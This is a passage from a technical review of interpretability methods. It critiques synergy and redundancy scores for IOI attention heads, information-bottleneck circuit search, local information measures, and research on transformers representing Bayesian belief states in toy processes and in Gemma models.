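Aghilar and colleagues report as their main finding that heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11 are "nearly invisible" to ordinary activation patching but have substantial synergy. The single-head score behind this claim is π, the gain when C is empty, which means that all ten heads are ablated while the other 134 heads and the MLPs still work. The score therefore measures the effect of restoring one head while the other nine stay ablated, not the effect of removing one head from the intact model.

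By this measure, head 10.0 has a score of −0.235, so restoring it unexpectedly reduces the logit difference. The effect is easy to see because it is larger in magnitude than those of four of the other nine heads, including an S-inhibition head with a score of 0.222.

The sign makes sense because head 10.0 is a name mover, and without the S-inhibition heads it probably copies the wrong name too often. In its most favourable combination, the same head raises the logit difference by 0.783. Wang and colleagues found the name movers by path patching, so discovering them did not require a synergy score.

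A second experiment covered 26 heads, and many single-head scores changed:

| Head | Role | π among 10 heads | π among 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.616 |
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.525 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.020 | 0.069 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.017 |

Of the three supposedly invisible heads, only 4.11 has a small score in both experiments. Head 8.6 goes from the highest score of the ten to almost nothing, because the heads it works with are now ablated too. A score of this kind belongs to a head and a list of other heads, so researchers should always report the list. (The 26 heads are also not quite those of Wang and colleagues. They include four name movers, six backups and three previous-token heads, compared with three, eight and two in the original circuit.)

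### What the scores leave open

The word "redundancy" can also mislead here. Head 9.6 has a π of 0.153 but a redundancy of 1.368, far more than it contributes by itself. In its least favourable combination, restoring it lowers the logit difference by 1.214, and the formula includes this harm in the redundancy. Aghilar and colleagues attribute the negative value to backup behaviour, but their table lists 9.6 as an ordinary name mover.

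Redundancy is also the least well validated part of the method. On synthetic data with a known structure, the estimates for pairs of inputs correlated at 0.91 with the true synergies but only 0.26 with the true redundancies. One possible reason is that a network trained on two copies of the same input can rely on one and ignore the other, so it does not use the inputs redundantly even though the data are redundant.

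The computation also takes too long for large numbers of heads. The experiment with ten heads took about 21 minutes on one processor. At the same speed, testing all 67 million combinations of 26 heads would take more than two and a half years. Larger analyses therefore have to sample combinations, and a sample can miss the extreme values that define the scores.

Stochastic Hi-Fi adds causal evidence to a recorded synergy score and measures how the heads in a circuit depend on each other, but it doesn't show what they pass on. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) gives an example of that kind of explanation by breaking down the attention of head 5.5, the induction head among the ten, into learned features. The two that contributed most to its attention from the second "John" to "went" were a feature for names and a feature for tokens that follow a name. Editing these features removed the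 induction pattern entirely.

### Searching by compression

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, use the information bottleneck to find a circuit. In the dispute described earlier, the bottleneck was a hypothesis about what networks do during training. Here the network is already trained, and the bottleneck is a criterion for choosing among its components:

minimise −I(Y;C) + β I(G;C).

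Y is the model's output, G is the activity of the whole model, and C is the activity of the circuit. The first term rewards a circuit for carrying information about the output, and the second penalises it for carrying any other information. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms.

To apply this, Bian and colleagues give every attention head a gate λ between 0 and 1 and replace its activation h with

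λh + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the head's own activations. With λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and with λ = 0 only noise passes. If h is Gaussian, each of its entries transmits

½ log₂[1 + λ²/(1 − λ)²]

bits, which is 0.01 bits for a gate of 0.1, 0.5 bits for a gate of 0.5, and 3.2 bits for a gate of 0.9. These amounts describe the noisy version of the model, not the original.

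The mutual information terms in the objective are too hard to calculate, so the method minimises an upper bound. One part measures how far the noisy model's output probabilities are from the original model's, and the other penalises the information the gates let through. Gradient descent adjusts all the gates together, and the heads with the highest λ form the circuit. A second version puts gates on edges.

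Adjusting the gates together helps when either of two heads is enough for a behaviour. Plain attribution patching can miss both heads in this case, but a joint search would detect the damage when both gates close. The penalty still favours closing one of them, though, and Bian and colleagues explicitly want to exclude redundant components. Excluding them keeps the circuit small but conflicts with the completeness that Wang and colleagues required, because a backup head is redundant until the main heads fail.

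### How well the compressed circuits perform

Bian and colleagues tested the method on IOI and Greater-Than, a task in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should choose a number above 41. They compared the method with ACDC, attribution patching and subnetwork probing, an older method that also trains a mask.

| Test in GPT-2 small | Result for IBCircuit |
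|---|---|
| Recovering the known IOI heads | Better than the other methods |
| Recovering the known Greater-Than heads | Worse than ACDC |
| IOI performance with few heads | Higher logit difference than the other methods |
| IOI performance with more than 90 heads | Lower logit difference than the other methods |
| Greater-Than performance with few heads | Worse than ACDC |
| Circuits of edges, both tasks | Better than ACDC and edge attribution patching |

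The results are strongest for edges. On Greater-Than, even very sparse edge circuits gave correct years a probability more than 50 percentage points higher than incorrect ones. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and about 2.2 million edges, the method achieved a higher logit difference than edge attribution patching when the circuits kept 30,000 to 70,000 edges.

A higher logit difference does not always mean a better circuit, though Bian and colleagues treat it that way. In IOI, a circuit that leaves out the negative name movers can have a higher logit difference than the full model, even though the model uses those heads. Bian and colleagues also report how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the model's, which is a better test of faithfulness.

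It is less clear how much the information theory contributes. When the researchers trained the gates without the compression penalty, recovery of the known IOI heads was only slightly worse, but it was much worse when they left out the output-matching part. Methods that train a mask usually aim to match outputs, so most of the success on this test comes from a part that does not require the bottleneck. The penalty made more difference on Greater-Than, where replacing it with the one from subnetwork probing gave clearly worse circuits, except when they had fewer than 20 heads.

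The search does not require researchers to design corrupted prompts for each task, which Bian and colleagues also present as an advantage, but they still used corrupted prompts to evaluate the circuits. Gaussian noise is also a choice of replacement value, and a circuit that works when the activations around it are replaced with noise may not be the best one when they are replaced with activations from other sentences. As with other circuit-finding methods, the circuit it finds may not be the only one that can account for the behaviour. The method outputs a list of heads or edges, and researchers still have to work out what they do.

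### Looking for synergy token by token

The average synergy of two heads does not show when they interact. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues propose using local information measures, which give a value for each event, to find the tokens and heads where synergy occurs. Researchers could then search for circuits there.

The local mutual information between two particular values is

i(x;y) = log₂[p(y|x) / p(y)].

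It is positive if seeing x makes y more likely and negative if it makes y less likely. Its average over all events is the ordinary mutual information. For the AND gate, the four events give these values in bits:

| X₁, X₂ | Y | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both | Redundancy minus synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.415 | −0.585 | 0.415 | −0.585 |
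| 1, 0 | 0 | −0.585 | 0.415 | 0.415 | −0.585 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The last column averages to −0.189, the balance calculated earlier, but the values differ between events. Redundancy dominates when both coins are 0, because either coin alone determines the output. When the coins differ, the one that shows 1 makes the wrong output seem more likely, and the balance is negative. In a language model, two heads might similarly interact synergistically at the word "to" in an IOI sentence and hardly anywhere else. A researcher could then start path patching from those two heads at that word.

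Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used only averages and left this idea to future work. No published study seems to have carried it out. Zhang and colleagues probably came closest, but they did not trace a circuit for a particular task.

The proposal would narrow the search, which is useful because there are so many pairs of heads. But it would have most of the same problems as the averages. Estimating the probabilities would still take many examples, even if the result is about one token, and the choice of redundancy measure would still matter. For circuit discovery, the model's output at the same token would make more sense as the target than the heads' outputs at the next one.

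Another difficulty with the Gaussian formula is that a peak in local mutual information may mark a token at which both heads write unusually strongly, whether or not they interact. For example, if the output lengths of two heads have a correlation of 0.9, their local mutual information is 1.2 bits when both lengths are average and 3.9 bits when both are two standard deviations above average.

The IOI task would be a good first test of local synergy, since researchers already know many of the relevant heads and positions. If local synergy identified the known interactions better than a simple measure such as output length, it would be worth trying on behaviours whose circuits are unknown.

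### Predicting activations from the data

A different approach starts from what a network must keep track of to predict its training data as well as possible. According to computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, a predictor can treat two pasts as the same exactly when they lead to the same probabilities for the entire future. Grouping pasts this way gives a summary that discards as much of the past as possible without losing any information about what comes next.

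The theory is easiest to apply when a hidden Markov model generates the data. Such a process has a hidden state that changes at random, and it emits tokens with probabilities that depend on the state. An observer sees only the tokens. The best the observer can do is to maintain a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state, and update it by Bayes' rule after every token:

new belief = ηT⁽ᶻ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ᶻ⁾).

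Here η is the old belief, and T⁽ᶻ⁾ is the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another while emitting token z. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. The points that actually occur can form a fractal.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, calculated such patterns before looking for them in trained transformers. For Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens, linear regression found a plane in the 64-dimensional residual stream in which the activations reproduced the predicted fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when the researchers fitted the regression on 20 percent of the data and tested it on the rest, but disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

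Another process repeatedly generates two random bits followed by their XOR, so different beliefs can give the same next-token prediction. The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 before either random bit, but the token after it is random in the first case and determined by the two bits in the second. Distances between the network's representations agreed closely with distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) and much less with distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The whole pattern was present across all the layers together but not in any single layer.

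These are unusually specific predictions, but the test is still a form of probing. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network uses the beliefs or has a circuit for updating them. Optimal prediction also does not require beliefs to be linearly readable. They mention a hand-built transformer that solves the XOR process perfectly without representing beliefs linearly.

### From beliefs to an attention pattern

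Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, looked for the circuit. Bayes' rule works through the tokens one at a time, and each update depends on the belief before it. An attention head in the first layer can't do this. It adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens at once, and each contribution depends only on its own token and position. The best such a head can do, they argue, is to start from the belief without any context and add a separate correction for every token:

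constrained belief = π + Σₛ [P(current state | token s) − π],

where π is now the starting belief.

Mess3 has three states, each with its own token (0, 1 or 2). At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits its current state's token with probability α and each of the other two tokens with probability (1 − α)/2. In this example, x = 0.15 and α = 0.6.

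Suppose the observer sees 0 and then 1. By itself, a 0 raises the probability of state 1 from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. But the state may have changed since then, which multiplies the correction by 1 − 3x = 0.55 per step, reducing it to 0.147. The 1 has just appeared, so its correction is not reduced.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
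| Correction for the 0, one step ago | +0.147 | −0.073 | −0.073 |
| Correction for the 1, just seen | −0.133 | +0.267 | −0.133 |
| Constrained belief | 0.347 | 0.527 | 0.127 |
| Full Bayesian belief | 0.316 | 0.513 | 0.171 |

The constrained belief is close to the correct one but not equal to it, because Bayes' rule multiplies evidence where the head can only add it. (The paper also writes the equation with matrices normalised row by row. For Mess3, that version gives smaller corrections in the same directions.)

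The equation implies that a head's attention to a token n places back should be proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ, whatever the token is. It also implies that the value vectors, which determine what the head writes, should point in three directions, one for each token, and form a triangle. Piotrowski and colleagues found both patterns in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. The residual stream showed the fractal of the constrained beliefs after the attention module and that of the full Bayesian beliefs after the MLP.

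The theory also explains why some networks need a second head. If x is greater than 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative. At x = 0.5, the process never stays in the same state, so a token that points to state 1 now is evidence against state 1 at the next step and weaker evidence for it at the step after. The corrections therefore have to alternate in sign, by factors of 1, −0.5, 0.25 and so on, which one head can't do because attention weights can't be negative. Two heads can do it by writing in opposite directions, one for even distances and the other for odd ones. Networks with two heads learned this arrangement, while networks with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and made worse predictions.

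### How far the theory leads the search

This is the closest connection between the two traditions so far, because the theory explains the circuit's form and also provides a way to recognise it. It avoids the main weakness of the synergy scores, which can show that heads interact but not what they compute. But like the rotation algorithm for modular addition, the account depends on knowing the task's structure.

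Piotrowski and colleagues first observed that attention decayed at about the rate 1 − 3x. They then assumed that the head carries out constrained updating and derived the remaining relations from this. Some of the agreement between the theory and the network is therefore a consistency check, not a prediction. They compared weights and activations with the theory but did not patch them, which matters less in a one-layer network because information has few other routes to take.

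Some details did not fit the theory. The embeddings of tokens in the first two positions lay along the predicted lines but pointed the opposite way. The constrained equation matched best for α between 0.2 and 0.6, and the discrepancies grew outside this range. This may be partly because adding corrections stops producing valid probabilities. With x = 0.15, a long run of the same token pushes the sum above 1 once α exceeds about 0.63. The theory also doesn't derive how the MLP turns the constrained beliefs into nearly correct ones.

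Optimal prediction is a standard for behaviour on the true data source, which a network trained on a limited sample could meet on some sequences but not others. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) notes that computational mechanics makes no prediction about generalisation from training sequences to held-out ones. The study instead bases its hypothesis about generalisation on features of the transformer architecture.

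### Belief states beyond toy data

Natural text has no known list of hidden states, and any such list would be far too long for a network to store a probability for every entry. A network could instead represent independent variables separately. Five variables with three values each have 243 joint states, so a general belief over them requires 242 numbers, while five separate beliefs require only ten. According to Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, a follow-up by Shai and colleagues found that transformers do this when several hidden Markov models generate the data together, though the data were still synthetic. The separate beliefs occupied nearly perpendicular parts of the residual stream.

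Jerpelea moved closer to real language by adding a hidden variable to it. While the language model Gemma-2-2B wrote ordinary text, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated feature directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each new token the active direction had a 5 percent chance of switching to a neighbour. An ideal observer who knows the ring and the writing model can calculate the correct belief about the active direction at every token.

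A new transformer with 110 million parameters, trained only on the text, partly learned to represent this belief. A linear probe explained 49 percent of the variance in the ideal observer's beliefs. It identified the active direction 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the ideal observer and 12.5 percent for guessing. However, the explained variance was still 41 percent for a control model whose training text jumped between the eight directions without following a ring. Most of the explained variance therefore comes from recognising the eight kinds of text, and only the remaining 8 percentage points suggest that the model learned how the variable moves.

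The arrangement of the eight directions in the model's activations is better evidence of that. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each direction, using only the text before the first change so that no trace of a neighbouring direction could remain. Of the 2,520 ways to order eight points on a ring, the true order fitted these averages best. In the control models, the true order did not fit unusually well. Jerpelea ran no interventions, so we don't know whether the model uses the belief to predict the next token.

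Researchers cannot calculate the beliefs beforehand for an existing language model, so they have to look for shapes in its activity that might represent beliefs and then test them. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of learned features whose activity fills a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. A triangle alone is weak evidence, because three unrelated features can produce one. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the shape predicts the next token better than the best single feature does.

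Five of the 13 candidate groups passed this test, either near the corners or in the interior of the shape. None of the three control groups made from random sets of features passed. But with only three controls, all of them would fail about 23 percent of the time even if random groups passed as often as the candidates did.

Levinson also tried to move the model's activations from one corner to another and had a second model judge whether the text changed as expected. Only one group both passed the prediction test and responded clearly to this steering. Its corners seem to correspond to writing in the first, second and third person. It scored 0.419 on steering, higher than any other group, though the control groups scored as high as 0.358.

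Even this group is a doubtful example of a belief. It passed the prediction test near the corners but failed in the interior, where the model would be uncertain between the alternatives and a belief should differ most from a simple category. The judging model also could not reliably recognise the second-person corner, even in unsteered text. Levinson describes the findings as preliminary. They identify places in a large model where belief updating might occur, but not yet a circuit that carries it out.
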